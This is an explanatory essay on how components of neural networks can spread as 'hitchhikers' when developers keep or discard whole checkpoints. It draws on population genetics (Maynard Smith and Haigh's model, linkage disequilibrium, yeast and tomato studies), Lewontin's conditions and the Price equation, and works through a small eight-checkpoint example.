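# Hitchhiking network components: what happens to the parts of a neural network when developers select whole models

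## What happens to the parts of a model when developers keep or discard it whole?

A hitchhiking component is a part of a neural network that becomes more common because developers chose the models containing it for some other reason. The name comes from genetics, where a useless gene can spread because it is next to a useful one on a chromosome. The same effect can easily happen in neural networks because developers usually keep, copy or delete a model whole.

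The model that developers keep or delete is a very long list of numbers called weights. A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by, so they determine the output. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time over thousands of steps. Every so often, the training program saves all the weights to disk as a checkpoint, which is a working model that developers can test, release, or train further.

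Researchers can also pick out components inside a model. A component might be a layer, which is one stage in the model's calculations, or an attention head, a unit within a layer that carries information from one position in a text to another. It might be an adapter, a small set of extra weights that someone trains on top of a finished model without changing the rest. Or it might be a circuit, a group of units that together do one job. Circuits aren't labeled in the model's file, so researchers have to find them by experiment.

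When developers train a new model from a checkpoint, the new model starts with an exact copy of every component of the old one, including any that contributed nothing to the old model's success. Further training then changes these components, sometimes a good deal. A chain of models, each starting from the weights of an earlier one, is called a lineage.

### How developers choose

Developers mostly choose models by testing each candidate on a set of questions held back from training and comparing the scores. Each score is for the whole model, and individual layers and heads are not scored separately.

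Sometimes the candidates are models being trained in parallel. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained dozens of models at once, each with its own settings, such as the learning rate, which governs how far the weights move at each step. Under one of their rules, the program replaced the weights and settings of any model in the bottom fifth of the ranking with those of a model drawn at random from the top fifth. It then changed the copied settings slightly and continued training.

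Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. Eight learners trained in parallel on one base model, each with its own adapter, and a learner whose score fell too far behind the best of its peers copied the weights of a stronger one. Copying alone accounted for much of the improvement. On a collection of logic puzzles, with deliberately poor starting settings, eight independent runs averaged 40.9% late in training. Eight runs that could copy one another, with no changes to the settings, averaged 70.1%. Changing the settings as well raised the average to 76.4%.

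More often the candidates are checkpoints from a single run, and the developers want one. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied this choice in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower task. Their runs left between 10 and 31 checkpoints each, and the median gap between the best and worst checkpoint of a run was 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. Across 60 runs on mathematics, picking the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on some 300 held-back questions beat keeping the last one by only 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35. Picking by validation loss, which measures how little probability a model gives to the reference answers, was 0.70 points worse than keeping the last one. So which checkpoint survives, with everything inside it, may depend a fair amount on luck in the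 test questions.

Developers also don't always choose the highest-scoring model. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of Japanese language models whose developers saved a checkpoint every 250 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They wanted a model that could find facts in long texts, but they kept the checkpoint that best balanced that skill against general writing in Japanese. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a model that shortens the material a coding agent has to read. Of five checkpoints, the one from step 2,200 did slightly better than the others on the overall measures, but the developers released the one from step 2,000 because only that one passed all four of their tests on real work.

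Developers may also select a checkpoint for how well it serves as a starting point for further training. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), an account of further training on the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 models, the developers judged checkpoints from one stage this way, comparing the results of fine-tuning with and without that stage. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a procedure that repeats this selection at every stage, using the weights of the chosen checkpoint to start the next.

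### Discarding models and making descendants

Discarding one model and making descendants from another are separate acts, though people call both "selection". A team that releases one of 31 checkpoints and discards the other 30 has not made any descendants.

Descent can be just as unequal when nobody discards any models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. One tree starts from a Granite 3.1 model by IBM. Only two of that model's eighteen children had children of their own, although the other sixteen were still on the site.

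The developers of Soofi S, a German-English language model, both kept and discarded whole checkpoints, as described in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026). Late in training, the team ran a stage of 11,920 steps, saw no clear gain on its benchmarks and dropped the resulting checkpoints. It then started the next stage from the checkpoint at step 1,056,000, where the dropped stage had begun. This discarded any changes the dropped stage had made to individual components, whether helpful or harmful.

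Earlier, the same team had trained twelve small models on different mixtures of data and ranked them to decide what the large model should train on. The team reused the top-ranked model's data mixture but not its weights, so none of that model's layers or heads could have hitchhiked. Components can hitchhike only in a lineage where weights pass from one model to another.

### Sites, variants and linkage

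Some of the terms geneticists use to track parts within a whole also apply to neural networks. A site is a place in the network where models can differ, such as a particular attention head in the twelfth layer, and its variants are the forms found there. Geneticists also call these a locus and its alleles. The comparison works best among models that share a layout, as fine-tuned copies of one checkpoint normally do.

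Linkage is the tendency of parts to pass to descendants together, and it is complete when developers copy a checkpoint whole. In one experiment by Jaderberg and colleagues, each member of the population was a pair of networks: a generator, which produced images, and a discriminator, which learned to tell those images from real ones. The score depended only on the generator's images, yet whenever a good pair replaced a poor one, the program copied both networks and all their settings. The discriminator had helped train the generator, which learned by trying to fool it, but the copying rule did not depend on this.

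Recombination makes a descendant from parts of different parents, which breaks linkage. Xu and colleagues recombined only settings. When a learner took over a stronger one's weights, it copied them all together, but it took each setting from either the stronger learner or its own previous state, with equal probability. A good learning rate could therefore spread without the settings that had accompanied it. Developers can also recombine weights by merging several models into one. Laufer and colleagues liken merging to sexual reproduction and fine-tuning to asexual reproduction, and they found that merges were considerably rarer than other kinds of descent.

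### Eight checkpoints

In an invented example used from here on, eight checkpoints share a layout and differ at two sites. At the first site, some carry variant A, which raises the evaluation score. At the second, some carry variant B, which has no effect. Three checkpoints have both A and B, one has only A, one has only B, and three have neither. The developers test all eight, keep the four with A, and make two descendants from each.

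| | At the start | After discarding | After copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Share with A | 4/8 | 4/4 | 8/8 |
| Share with B | 4/8 | 3/4 | 6/8 |

A goes from half the population to all of it, as hoped. B goes from half to three quarters, even though it didn't raise any model's score.

In this case, B's share rises only when the developers discard models. Making two descendants from every survivor doubles the number of copies without changing the shares. In other cases, copying alone can raise B's share. If the developers had kept all eight checkpoints and made one extra descendant from each of the four with A, there would have been twelve models, eight with A and seven with B. B's share would have risen from 50% to 58%.

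B's final share also depends on how often it starts in the same model as A. A and B are each in half of the eight models, so independent placement would put them together in two. Here they are together in three. If they had been together in only two, B's share would have gone from 4/8 to 2/4 and back to 4/8.

This example is simpler than practice. Real checkpoints differ in far more than two places, and further training would change the copies. The developers in the example also identify the carriers of A without error, which the results of Chang and colleagues give little reason to expect. These simplifications keep the arithmetic short, but B can rise without any of them.

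### Lineages as the evolving units

An evolutionary account of model development already exists, and it places selection at the level of the whole model. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, takes whole trained models and their lineages as the things that evolve. The step-by-step adjustment of weights inside one training run counts as development, roughly as an animal's growth does. A population of models is then Darwinian when four conditions hold over some period:

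- Descendants inherit substantial structure from their parents, such as weights, architecture, training recipe or dataset.
- Through such inherited changes, lineages come to differ in their "encodings", meaning which states of the world their predictions tell apart.
- The better a lineage's expected success in use, the likelier developers are to copy it, keep it or train further models from it.
- That success depends on how the whole model performs across the relevant tasks.

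The inheritance condition is broad. The twelve trial models behind Soofi S could meet it, even though the winner passed on its data mixture but no weights. Dalla Riva's own experiments also track the inheritance of a training recipe. In one of them, tiny language models varied in how much of their training code kept its brackets, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models that best distinguished well-formed code from scrambled code were the most likely to become parents, and over 25 generations the average setting rose from 0.47 to 0.89. This is a good demonstration that selection among models can shift a heritable trait, but it leaves open what happens to the components inside the models.

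Dalla Riva adds stricter requirements for the standard mathematics of evolving populations to apply. For example, developers must choose parent models in proportion to their fitness, and a model's fitness must not depend on which other models are present. Dalla Riva does not claim that commercial models meet these requirements, and thinks laboratory populations are more likely to.

Population-based training combines features of development and evolution, because models are copied while they are still training. Each learner's own weight updates are probably best seen as development, and the overwriting of one learner by another as selection. Jaderberg and colleagues described a system with two timescales, the slower of which is closer to a genetic algorithm.

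The eight checkpoints satisfy all four conditions, provided the evaluation score tracks success in use, so they form a Darwinian population. The descendants inherit weights, the models differ in what they can do, the better ones leave descendants, and the developers judge each model whole. But the trait that Dalla Riva follows is the encoding, which depends only on a model's behaviour, and B does not affect behaviour. A checkpoint with A and B therefore has the same encoding as an otherwise identical one with A alone, so following the encoding cannot show whether B becomes more or less common.

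B is nevertheless now in six of the eight models, up from four. Since the descendants inherited B and it became more common, did selection act on it?

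## How does genetic hitchhiking spread a gene that does nothing useful?

B went from four models to six because it was mostly in the same models as A. In the 1970s geneticists worked out how large this effect can be for genes on the same chromosome, one of the long DNA molecules that parents pass to their offspring. Barton (2000) wrote in *Genetic hitchhiking*, a review of the theory, that selection on one gene inevitably disturbs others, even those with no effect on fitness (the expected number of offspring).

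The standard model comes from Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*. They wanted to explain why species with very different population sizes had similar amounts of genetic variation. If most variation has no effect on fitness, large populations should contain far more of it than small ones. They suspected that favourable genes were wiping out the variation around them as they spread. According to Charlesworth (2008), in *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome*, Kojima and Schaffer introduced the word "hitchhiking" in 1967, but their model had two linked mutations that were both under selection.

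### One mutation and its neighbours

In the simplest version of the model, each individual has one copy of each chromosome, as a checkpoint has one copy of each component. At one site, the favourable variant is A and the older form is a. At a second site on the same chromosome, some individuals have B and the rest have b, and neither affects fitness. (Maynard Smith and Haigh used the letters the other way round; the letters here match those used for the eight checkpoints.) A single mutation turns a into A in an individual that happens to have B, so the only A in the population is on the same chromosome as a B.

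The outcome depends on the selective advantage s and the recombination rate c. The selective advantage is how much more individuals with A reproduce than individuals with a, so s = 0.1 means they leave 10% more offspring. The recombination rate is the chance that an offspring gets the two sites from different parents. It is close to 0 for adjacent sites and reaches 0.5 for sites on different chromosomes.

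Let pₙ be the frequency of A in generation n, Qₙ the share of A-carriers that have b, and Rₙ the share of a-carriers that have b. At the start Q₀ = 0. Selection changes the frequency of A:

pₙ₊₁ = pₙ(1 + s) / (1 + s·pₙ)

The variant b can reach a chromosome with A only when an A-carrier mates with an a-carrier, which happens with probability 1 − pₙ₊₁, and recombination then separates the two sites, which happens with probability c. So

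Qₙ₊₁ = Qₙ + c(1 − pₙ₊₁)(Rₙ − Qₙ)

Exchange in the other direction lowers R:

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ − c·pₙ₊₁(Rₙ − Qₙ)

Subtracting one from the other shows that the gap between R and Q shrinks by a factor of 1 − c in every generation, so Rₙ − Qₙ = R₀(1 − c)ⁿ. Putting this into the equation for Q and adding up all the generations gives the share of the population that still has b once A has replaced a:

Q∞ = c·R₀ × the sum over all n of (1 − c)ⁿ(1 − pₙ₊₁)

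When c is much smaller than s, this is roughly

Q∞ / R₀ ≈ (c/s) × ln(1/p₀)

The left side is the fraction of b's original share that survives. On the right, ln is the natural logarithm, and p₀ is A's starting frequency, which is one in a million for a single mutation in a population of a million.

In that population, with s = 0.1 and c = 0.001, A needs about 145 generations to reach half the population. For most of that time its carriers mate almost entirely with non-carriers, and in each generation a chromosome with A has a one in a thousand chance of picking up its neighbouring site from a non-carrier. Over 145 generations those chances add up to about 0.145, compared with 0.138 from the approximate formula and 0.134 from the exact sum. Once A is common, most exchanges are between two A-carriers and make little difference. Doubling s would roughly halve the time available for recombination,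 which is why the result depends on the ratio of c to s.

If half the population starts with b, 13.4% of that half survives, so b ends at 6.7% and B at 93.3%. The table below gives other cases for a population of a million, using the exact values that Maynard Smith and Haigh calculated.

| s | c | c/s | Fraction of b's share that survives | Final share of B, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
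| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 99.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.134 | 93.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.130 | 93.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.513 | 74.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.498 | 75.1% |

Rows with the same ratio have nearly the same result, even though s differs tenfold. In the top row, c = 0, so the whole sum is zero. No b ever reaches a chromosome with A, so b disappears when a does. The same happens at every other site on the chromosome, so everyone ends up with all the variants the founding chromosome had, useful or not.

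B spread here only because the mutation happened to arise beside it. If A had arisen beside b, B would have fallen from 50% to 6.7%. When B and b are equally common, the two cases are equally likely and the average change is zero. Linkage to a favourable gene therefore makes a neutral variant's frequency much more erratic without raising it on average.

Most favourable mutations never spread this far. Maynard Smith and Haigh also simulated a population of 200 with s = 0.1 and c = 0.01, and the favourable mutation died out by chance in 70 of 87 runs. It took over in the other 17, and b vanished in 7 of those. The equations leave out this early risk of dying out by chance. A mutation that survives it tends to spread faster at first than the equations predict, so they slightly underestimate hitchhiking.

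In species with two copies of each chromosome, hitchhiking also depends on whether one copy of A is enough to help. If it is, then with s = 0.1 and a starting frequency of one in a million, b falls below a tenth of its original share when c is under about 0.00036. If only individuals with two copies benefit, c must be under about 0.00000001 for the same drop, because A stays rare for so long that recombination has time to separate it from its neighbours.

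Biologists can see the local loss of variation in real populations. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *The Effects of Linked Selection* describes drug-resistant malaria parasites from Thailand. Several of the genetic markers closest to the resistance gene showed no variation, but variation recovered further away. Fitting the hitchhiking model to these data suggests that resistance spread through the population in only about 40 generations.

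### How quickly recombination breaks an association

Linkage disequilibrium, written D, measures how much more often two variants, A and B, occur together than they would by chance. It is the frequency of individuals with both variants minus the product of the variants' separate frequencies. For the eight checkpoints at the start, D = 3/8 − (4/8 × 4/8) = 0.125.

Suppose a large population starts with the same frequencies, mates at random and is under no selection. In each generation, a fraction 1 − c of the offspring get both sites from one parent, and these have A and B together as often as the parents did. The remaining fraction c get the sites from two different parents, and these have A and B together only as often as chance predicts. The excess therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − c per generation:

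D(t) = D(0)(1 − c)ᵗ

Many geneticists write r instead of c. If the sites are on different chromosomes, c = 0.5, and D falls from 0.125 to 0.0625 in one generation and to 0.004 in five. D takes 69 generations to halve when c = 0.01 and 693 when c = 0.001, and it never changes when c = 0.

Selection can also bring D to zero without any recombination. After the developers discard the four checkpoints without A, all the survivors have A and three quarters have B, so D = 3/4 − (1 × 3/4) = 0. B keeps the share it gained, but the frequencies among the surviving models no longer show that it was associated with A.

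### When a harmful passenger spreads

A variant can hitchhike even if it does some harm. Suppose A adds 10% to the number of offspring, B takes away 3%, and the two never separate. Individuals with both leave about 7% more offspring than the rest, so the pair spreads, though it needs about 200 generations instead of 145 to reach half of a population of a million. If B took away 12%, the pair would normally die out, and the population would lose A as well. Whether a variant spreads therefore depends on the combined effect of its linked set, compared with the other sets in the population.

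Recombination makes it much harder for harmful hitchhiking genes to last. Once it produces a chromosome with A and b, its carriers have the full 10% advantage and replace those with A and B. If B were neutral, it would keep the share it had gained by then.

Payen, Sunshine and colleagues (2016) caution in *High-Throughput Identification of Adaptive Mutations in Experimentally Evolved Yeast Populations* that a mutation in a successful lineage did not necessarily help it, because harmful mutations can spread alongside beneficial ones. *Evidence for Hitchhiking of Deleterious Mutations within the Human Genome* (2011) reports that hitchhiking makes some harmful mutations more common and others less common, depending on which chromosomes they are on.

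*Indirect Evolution of Hybrid Lethality Due to Linkage with Selected Locus* (2013) describes a case in the monkeyflower *Mimulus guttatus*. A variant that kills some hybrids spread among plants at a copper mine because it was close to a gene under strong selection there. Researchers had not found the variant in neighbouring populations away from the mine. Mining began in the 1860s, so the study modelled a favourable gene that takes over almost completely within 150 generations. In the model, neutral variants that started at 5% rose to high frequency if they were within 0.5 centimorgans of the favourable gene. A centimorgan is a distance along a chromosome that corresponds to a recombination rate of about 1%.

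The rule about combined effects has an exception when harmful mutations are very frequent. In simulations from *The Influence of Deleterious Mutations on Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2011) with around 0.2 harmful mutations per genome per generation, a substantial fraction of the sets of mutations that took over the population were harmful overall. With so few undamaged genomes left, chance can eliminate the best ones, and without recombination the population has no easy way to rebuild them.

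### Does hitchhiking matter in nature?

Ohta and Kimura (1975), in *The effect of selected linked locus on heterozygosity of neutral alleles*, concluded that hitchhiking is generally unimportant. Kimura had developed the neutral theory, which explains most genetic variation by mutation and random drift, the chance changes in frequency in any finite population. He and Ohta calculated the total variation a neutral site would show before one variant took over or disappeared. A spreading gene reduced this total noticeably only if the recombination rate between the gene and the site (c) was smaller than the gene's selective advantage (s). They thought a favourable mutation would rarely arise that close to any particular neutral site, so linkage would matter mainly in populations that were small for a time, such as a new species.

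In their reply, *The hitch-hiking effect*, Haigh and Maynard Smith (1976) accepted the condition on c and s, but objected that most of Ohta and Kimura's analysis began with a favourable variant already spreading and then added a new neutral mutation nearby. In a large population, a favourable mutation should much more often arise near an existing neutral variant, because neutral variants can last for about as many generations as there are individuals, while favourable ones spread quickly. Even rare hitchhiking events add up over that time. In the original paper, Maynard Smith and Haigh had considered a population of a million in which a favourable gene takes over about once every 65 generations. Hitchhiking would then halve neutral variation in 49,000 to 491,000 generations, depending on s, compared with about a million for drift alone.

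The weak point, as they admitted, was that nobody knew how often favourable genes spread through a whole population. If the true rate was much lower than they assumed, their conclusion was wrong.

Ohta and Kimura (1976), in *Hitch-hiking effect*, raised a different objection. When conditions change, the variant that becomes useful has often been in the population at low frequency for a long time. Recombination has had time to put copies of it next to both B and b, so D is close to zero and the variant's spread favours neither. This explains why B stopped at three quarters among the eight checkpoints even though the developers copied each model whole. A was already in four models, one of which lacked B. If A had been in only one model, and that model had B, every descendant would have had both.

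Later evidence from fruit flies supports a larger role for hitchhiking than Ohta and Kimura gave it. Charlesworth cites work suggesting that favourable genes spread often enough in *Drosophila* to lower variation significantly across the genome, but doubts that this explains the original puzzle about different species. LibreTexts reports an estimate that selection on linked sites has removed 77% to 89% of the neutral variation in one fruit fly species. That figure also includes variation lost when selection removes harmful mutations along with nearby neutral variants.

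John Gillespie extended the idea to a neutral site near a series of spreading genes. Each time one spreads, the frequencies of the site's variants change abruptly, in a direction that depends on which variant happened to be beside the favourable mutation. Gillespie (2000), in *Genetic drift in an infinite population. The pseudohitchhiking model*, showed that these changes resemble random drift. He called the process genetic draft in *The neutral theory in an infinite population* (2000). Drift weakens as a population grows, but draft persists even in an infinite one, and under draft harmful variants take over more often in larger populations. Barton doubted that favourable genes spread often enough for this to matter much. LibreTexts treats the question as partly open because several kinds of linked selection leave similar traces, and geneticists are still working out how to tell them apart.

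The dispute is only about how often a favourable gene arises close enough to a neutral one to carry it along. In organisms that don't recombine, every gene is close enough. Charlesworth notes that by 1951 bacterial geneticists had seen the frequencies of neutral markers in their cultures change suddenly as favourable mutations spread.

### Forty populations of yeast

In *Pervasive Genetic Hitchhiking and Clonal Interference in 40 Evolving Yeast Populations*, Lang, Rice and colleagues (2013) observed this across whole genomes. They took 40 populations of asexual yeast, 14 with about a million cells and 26 with about 100,000, from an earlier experiment in which the yeast had grown in rich medium for 1,000 generations. They sequenced each population at 12 points in time and found 1,020 mutations that had reached a frequency of at least about 10%. Of these, 253 spread to every cell in their population.

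The mutations mostly rose and fell in groups, which Lang and colleagues called cohorts. Several mutations with unrelated functions would become common at the same time and then increase or decline together. In one population, mutations in three genes, *ELO1*, *GAS1* and *STE12*, spread over the first 545 generations. The team crossed the evolved yeast with its ancestor to measure each mutation's effect separately, and found that the *ELO1* mutation made no difference to growth.

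The clearest evidence comes from silent mutations, which change a gene's DNA without changing the protein it encodes and so usually have little effect. Among mutations that had already become fairly common, 26 of 107 silent ones (24%) took over their population, compared with 162 of 616 that changed a protein (26%). So once a mutation had become that common, being useless barely reduced its chance of taking over. These figures don't show that silent mutations have the same chance from the start, because they leave out mutations that never became common.

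Three or more mutations landed in each of 24 genes, compared with about two genes expected by chance, which suggests that mutations in those genes were useful. They took over the population 37% of the time, compared with 23% for other protein-changing mutations. However, among mutations that were initially spreading at the same rate, all kinds were equally likely to take over. That initial rate depends on both the mutation and the rest of the genome, so a useless mutation in a good genome did as well as a useful one in a poor genome.

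Many useful mutations also disappeared. Mutations in *WHI2* and *ROT2* appeared in many of the populations. In one population, a cohort with mutations in both genes was gaining on an earlier lineage. The earlier lineage then acquired a mutation in *YUR1* and a different one in *WHI2*, and eventually took over. The cohort went extinct, and all its mutations were lost. Geneticists call this clonal interference. Developers who discard a checkpoint likewise lose any good components it had.

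### Linkage drag in tomatoes

Plant breeders have a similar problem, called linkage drag. To give a tomato variety a disease-resistance gene from a wild relative, a breeder crosses the two and then crosses the resistant offspring with the cultivated variety again. This second step is called backcrossing, and repeating it for several generations should replace nearly all the wild DNA except the resistance gene.

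Backcrossing works well for removing wild DNA on other chromosomes. A wild variant there has a 50% chance of passing through each backcross, so its chance of surviving six is 1 in 64, or 1.6%. For a variant at recombination rate c from the resistance gene, the chance is (1 − c)⁶, because the breeder always keeps plants with the gene. At a distance of 1 cM, that is 94%.

*Plant Genome Structure*, a set of course notes from North Dakota State University, describes how Young and Tanksley measured the wild DNA around the gene *Tm-2* in 1989. They studied tomato varieties with a form of the gene that protects against tobacco mosaic virus. The varieties Vendor and Nova each had about 8 cM of wild DNA around the gene, while Craigella had 51 cM, including an entire arm of the chromosome. Stored seed from earlier generations of two breeding programmes showed that the breeders had rarely chosen plants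 in which recombination had cut the wild segment close to the gene. They had chosen whole plants, and a resistant plant with a long wild segment could look much like one with a short segment.

Once Young and Tanksley could see where the wild DNA ended, they could choose plants that carried less of it. Using a genetic marker near the gene, they cut the wild DNA on one side from 47 cM to 7 cM in a single generation. They estimated that two generations of this selection could achieve what would otherwise take about 100 backcrosses.

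The extra DNA is still widespread. According to *A catalogue of recombination coldspots in interspecific tomato hybrids* (2024), more than 90% of commercial tomato varieties get their resistance to tomato mosaic virus from this source. They carry a wild segment of around 60 million DNA letters, about three quarters of the chromosome. Recombination is rare within the segment but does occur, so breeders might still be able to shorten it. Rye breeders have the same difficulty with genes that restore pollen fertility. According to a calculation in *Effective Pollen-Fertility Restoration Is the Basis of Hybrid Rye Production* (2022), the donor segment still averages 45 cM after four backcrosses and 32 cM after six.

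Breeders usually don't know which of the extra genes do harm, so *Genomic sequencing combined with marker-assisted breeding effectively eliminates potential linkage drag* (2025), a study of tobacco, treats every linked wild gene as potentially harmful and tries to keep the whole segment as short as possible.

### A checkpoint as a chromosome with c = 0

When developers copy a checkpoint whole, c is zero for every pair of components in it. On a chromosome, nearby sites stay together longer than distant ones, but in a copied checkpoint an attention head in the second layer is as tightly linked to one in the fortieth as to its neighbour. The checkpoint is more like the entire genome of an asexual microbe, which *How does adaptation sweep through the genome* (2012) describes as completely linked. In the classical account of such microbes, a favourable mutation spreads with the whole genome in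 which it arose. *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection* (2021) notes that in bacteria this can eliminate variation across entire chromosomes.

Population-based training includes both extremes of c. The weights that Jaderberg and colleagues copied had a c of zero. The settings that Xu and colleagues recombined had a c of 0.5, the same as genes on different chromosomes, because any two settings had an even chance of coming from different learners.

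Selection among checkpoints can also be much stronger than in the genetic examples. In the numerical case above, carriers of A had 10% more offspring, and A took 145 generations to reach half the population. A team that trains only from the best of 31 checkpoints passes everything in that checkpoint to every descendant in one step. Harmful components spread the same way. A part that lowers a model's evaluation score by one point will be in every descendant if the rest of the model is good enough for the model to be selected anyway.

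The genetic comparison is exact only at the moment of copying, because further training changes the weights and merging can bring in parts from other models. A tomato breeder has about a 6% chance of losing an unwanted variant 1 centimorgan from the resistance gene after six backcrosses, and about a 63% chance after a hundred. By contrast, copying a whole checkpoint never separates a useless component from the rest, however many times developers do it.

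## Do hitchhiking components meet Lewontin's conditions?

Variant B rose from four of the eight checkpoints to six of their eight descendants without improving any of them. Whether this was natural selection depends on what natural selection requires, and the answer that biologists and philosophers quote most often comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

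1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Individuals of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more, so fitness is heritable.

A population evolves while all three conditions hold. Lewontin did not require any particular mechanism of inheritance, and he thought the principles could apply to molecules, cells and species as well as organisms.

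Lewontin's conditions can also apply to software. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development will meet all three, because AI systems differ, new ones resemble old ones, and some spread faster than others. This argument is about whole systems and requires very little resemblance. A system trained from scratch counts as resembling an earlier one if its developers reused the earlier system's architecture or data. The requirement has to be stricter for components, because developers can reuse a system's data without reusing any of its layers.

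Lewontin changed the third principle in a 1980 version, so that the trait has to be heritable but fitness does not. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, explains why this is better. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable. The next generation will be taller on average even if its tall and short members all have the same number of offspring, so height can evolve without fitness being heritable.

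The eight checkpoints are an example. A has just gone from half the population to all of it, yet the descendants have no differences in fitness to inherit, because they all have A and so get the same score.

### Does B pass?

The first condition is variation. Four checkpoints have B and four do not. B has no effect on behaviour, but this difference still counts as variation because Lewontin's list also includes form. Attention heads with different weights differ in form, even if the model's output is the same. Biologists often treat genes this way too. Bourrat (2014), in *How to Read ‘Heritability’ in the Recipe Approach to Natural Selection*, points out that a genotype can itself be the trait under study.

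The second condition is that variants differ in how much they reproduce. The developers kept three of the four checkpoints with B and made six descendants from them, an average of 1.5 for each of the original four. They kept one of the four without B and made two descendants from it, an average of 0.5, or a third as many.

This was not just chance. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, reads Lewontin's second principle as a claim about the probability of surviving and reproducing, regardless of what actually happens. That reading excludes random drift, because under drift every variant has the same chances, but it does not exclude B. A checkpoint picked at random from those with B has a three in four chance of survival, compared with one in four for the rest, even though each checkpoint's own chances depend only on whether it has A.

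The third condition is inheritance. B meets it because a copy of a checkpoint has B if and only if the original does.

B therefore meets the 1980 version in full. The 1970 version is harder to apply because it compares the success of parents with the success of their offspring, and here all the offspring are equally good. It applies more easily to the other procedure described earlier, in which the developers keep all eight checkpoints and make one extra descendant from each of the four with A. If a surviving checkpoint counts as one of its own descendants, checkpoints with B contribute an average of 1.75 models each to the next round, and those without B contribute 1.25. If the developers repeat the procedure, the averages are about 1.86 and 1.4. Models with B contribute more on average in both rounds, so B also meets the 1970 version.

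So the spread of B is evolution by natural selection if Lewontin's conditions are taken literally. Godfrey-Smith considers Lewontin's wording especially vulnerable to cases like this and would also require a trait to help cause the difference in reproduction.

### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions don't show how much of a change comes from differences in reproduction and how much from imperfect inheritance. George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates the two. In the notation of Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, with small changes, it is

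Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + E(wδ)/w̄

Here z is a model's value for some trait. For a variant, z is 1 if the model has it and 0 if not, so the average, z̄, is the variant's share of the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that share. A model has w descendants, and w̄ is the average of w. The transmission bias, δ, is the average value of z among a model's descendants minus the model's own value. E is the average over all parents.

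Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The first term is positive if models with the variant leave more descendants than models without it. The second term is the average transmission bias, with more weight on parents with more descendants.

The equation follows from the definitions. The average among the descendants is the total of w(z + δ) over all the parents, divided by the total of w, which equals E(wz)/w̄ + E(wδ)/w̄. Subtracting the old average, z̄, turns the first term into Cov(w, z)/w̄ and leaves the second unchanged.

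The values for the eight checkpoints are:

| | Number of models | w | z for A | z for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eight parents have eight descendants, so w̄ = 1. Copying changes nothing, so δ = 0 for every model that has descendants. The discarded models have no descendants to compare with, but their w is zero, so the second term is zero whatever value they get. That leaves the covariances:

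- For A, the average of wz is (4 × 2)/8 = 1. Subtracting 1 × 0.5 gives a covariance of 0.5.
- For B, the average of wz is (3 × 2)/8 = 0.75. Subtracting 1 × 0.5 gives a covariance of 0.25.

These are exactly the rises in the two variants' shares.

B's figure comes entirely from its association with A. In this example w is always twice a model's value for A, so B's covariance with w is twice its covariance with A. The covariance between A and B is the linkage disequilibrium, D, which was 0.125 at the start, so B's covariance with w was 0.25.

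### When inheritance cancels the gain

The second term, transmission, matters when descendants differ from their parents. If further training erases B from two of the six descendants that inherited it, B's share returns to 4/8. The covariance is still 0.25, but the transmission term is now −0.25, so the two cancel.

Lewontin's conditions hold here too, because carriers of B still leave more descendants, and those descendants are still more likely than the others to have B. Variation, unequal reproduction and inheritance therefore do not guarantee change. Godfrey-Smith gives a similar example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which a trait has a heritability of 0.74, meaning that the line that best predicts the offspring's trait from the parent's has a slope of 0.74. Fitter parents have more of the trait, but offspring tend to have slightly less of it than their parents, by just enough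 to leave the population unchanged.

Results from real networks give some reason to expect a transmission term. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) models inheritance between generations of AI models as random resampling of knowledge, and tests how closely trained networks fit that description. Training added approximation error, noise and the networks' own biases, and different kinds of learner departed from random resampling in opposite directions. These errors arise when knowledge is inherited through training, but not when a file of weights is copied.

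### What a covariance can show

The Price equation would give the same numbers if the developers had picked the same four survivors by lottery. A would still have a covariance of 0.5 and B one of 0.25, though neither variant would have affected the choice. Okasha and Otsuka stress that the equation is an identity, which redescribes a change that has already happened. A positive covariance might mean that the trait improves reproduction, but it might also come from selection on linked genes. Telling these apart requires a separate causal account.

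*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) instead uses the covariance in the equation as the definition of selection. By that definition, there was selection on B, with a strength of 0.25. The definition is broad but consistent, and its advantage is that anyone can apply it without first working out what B does.

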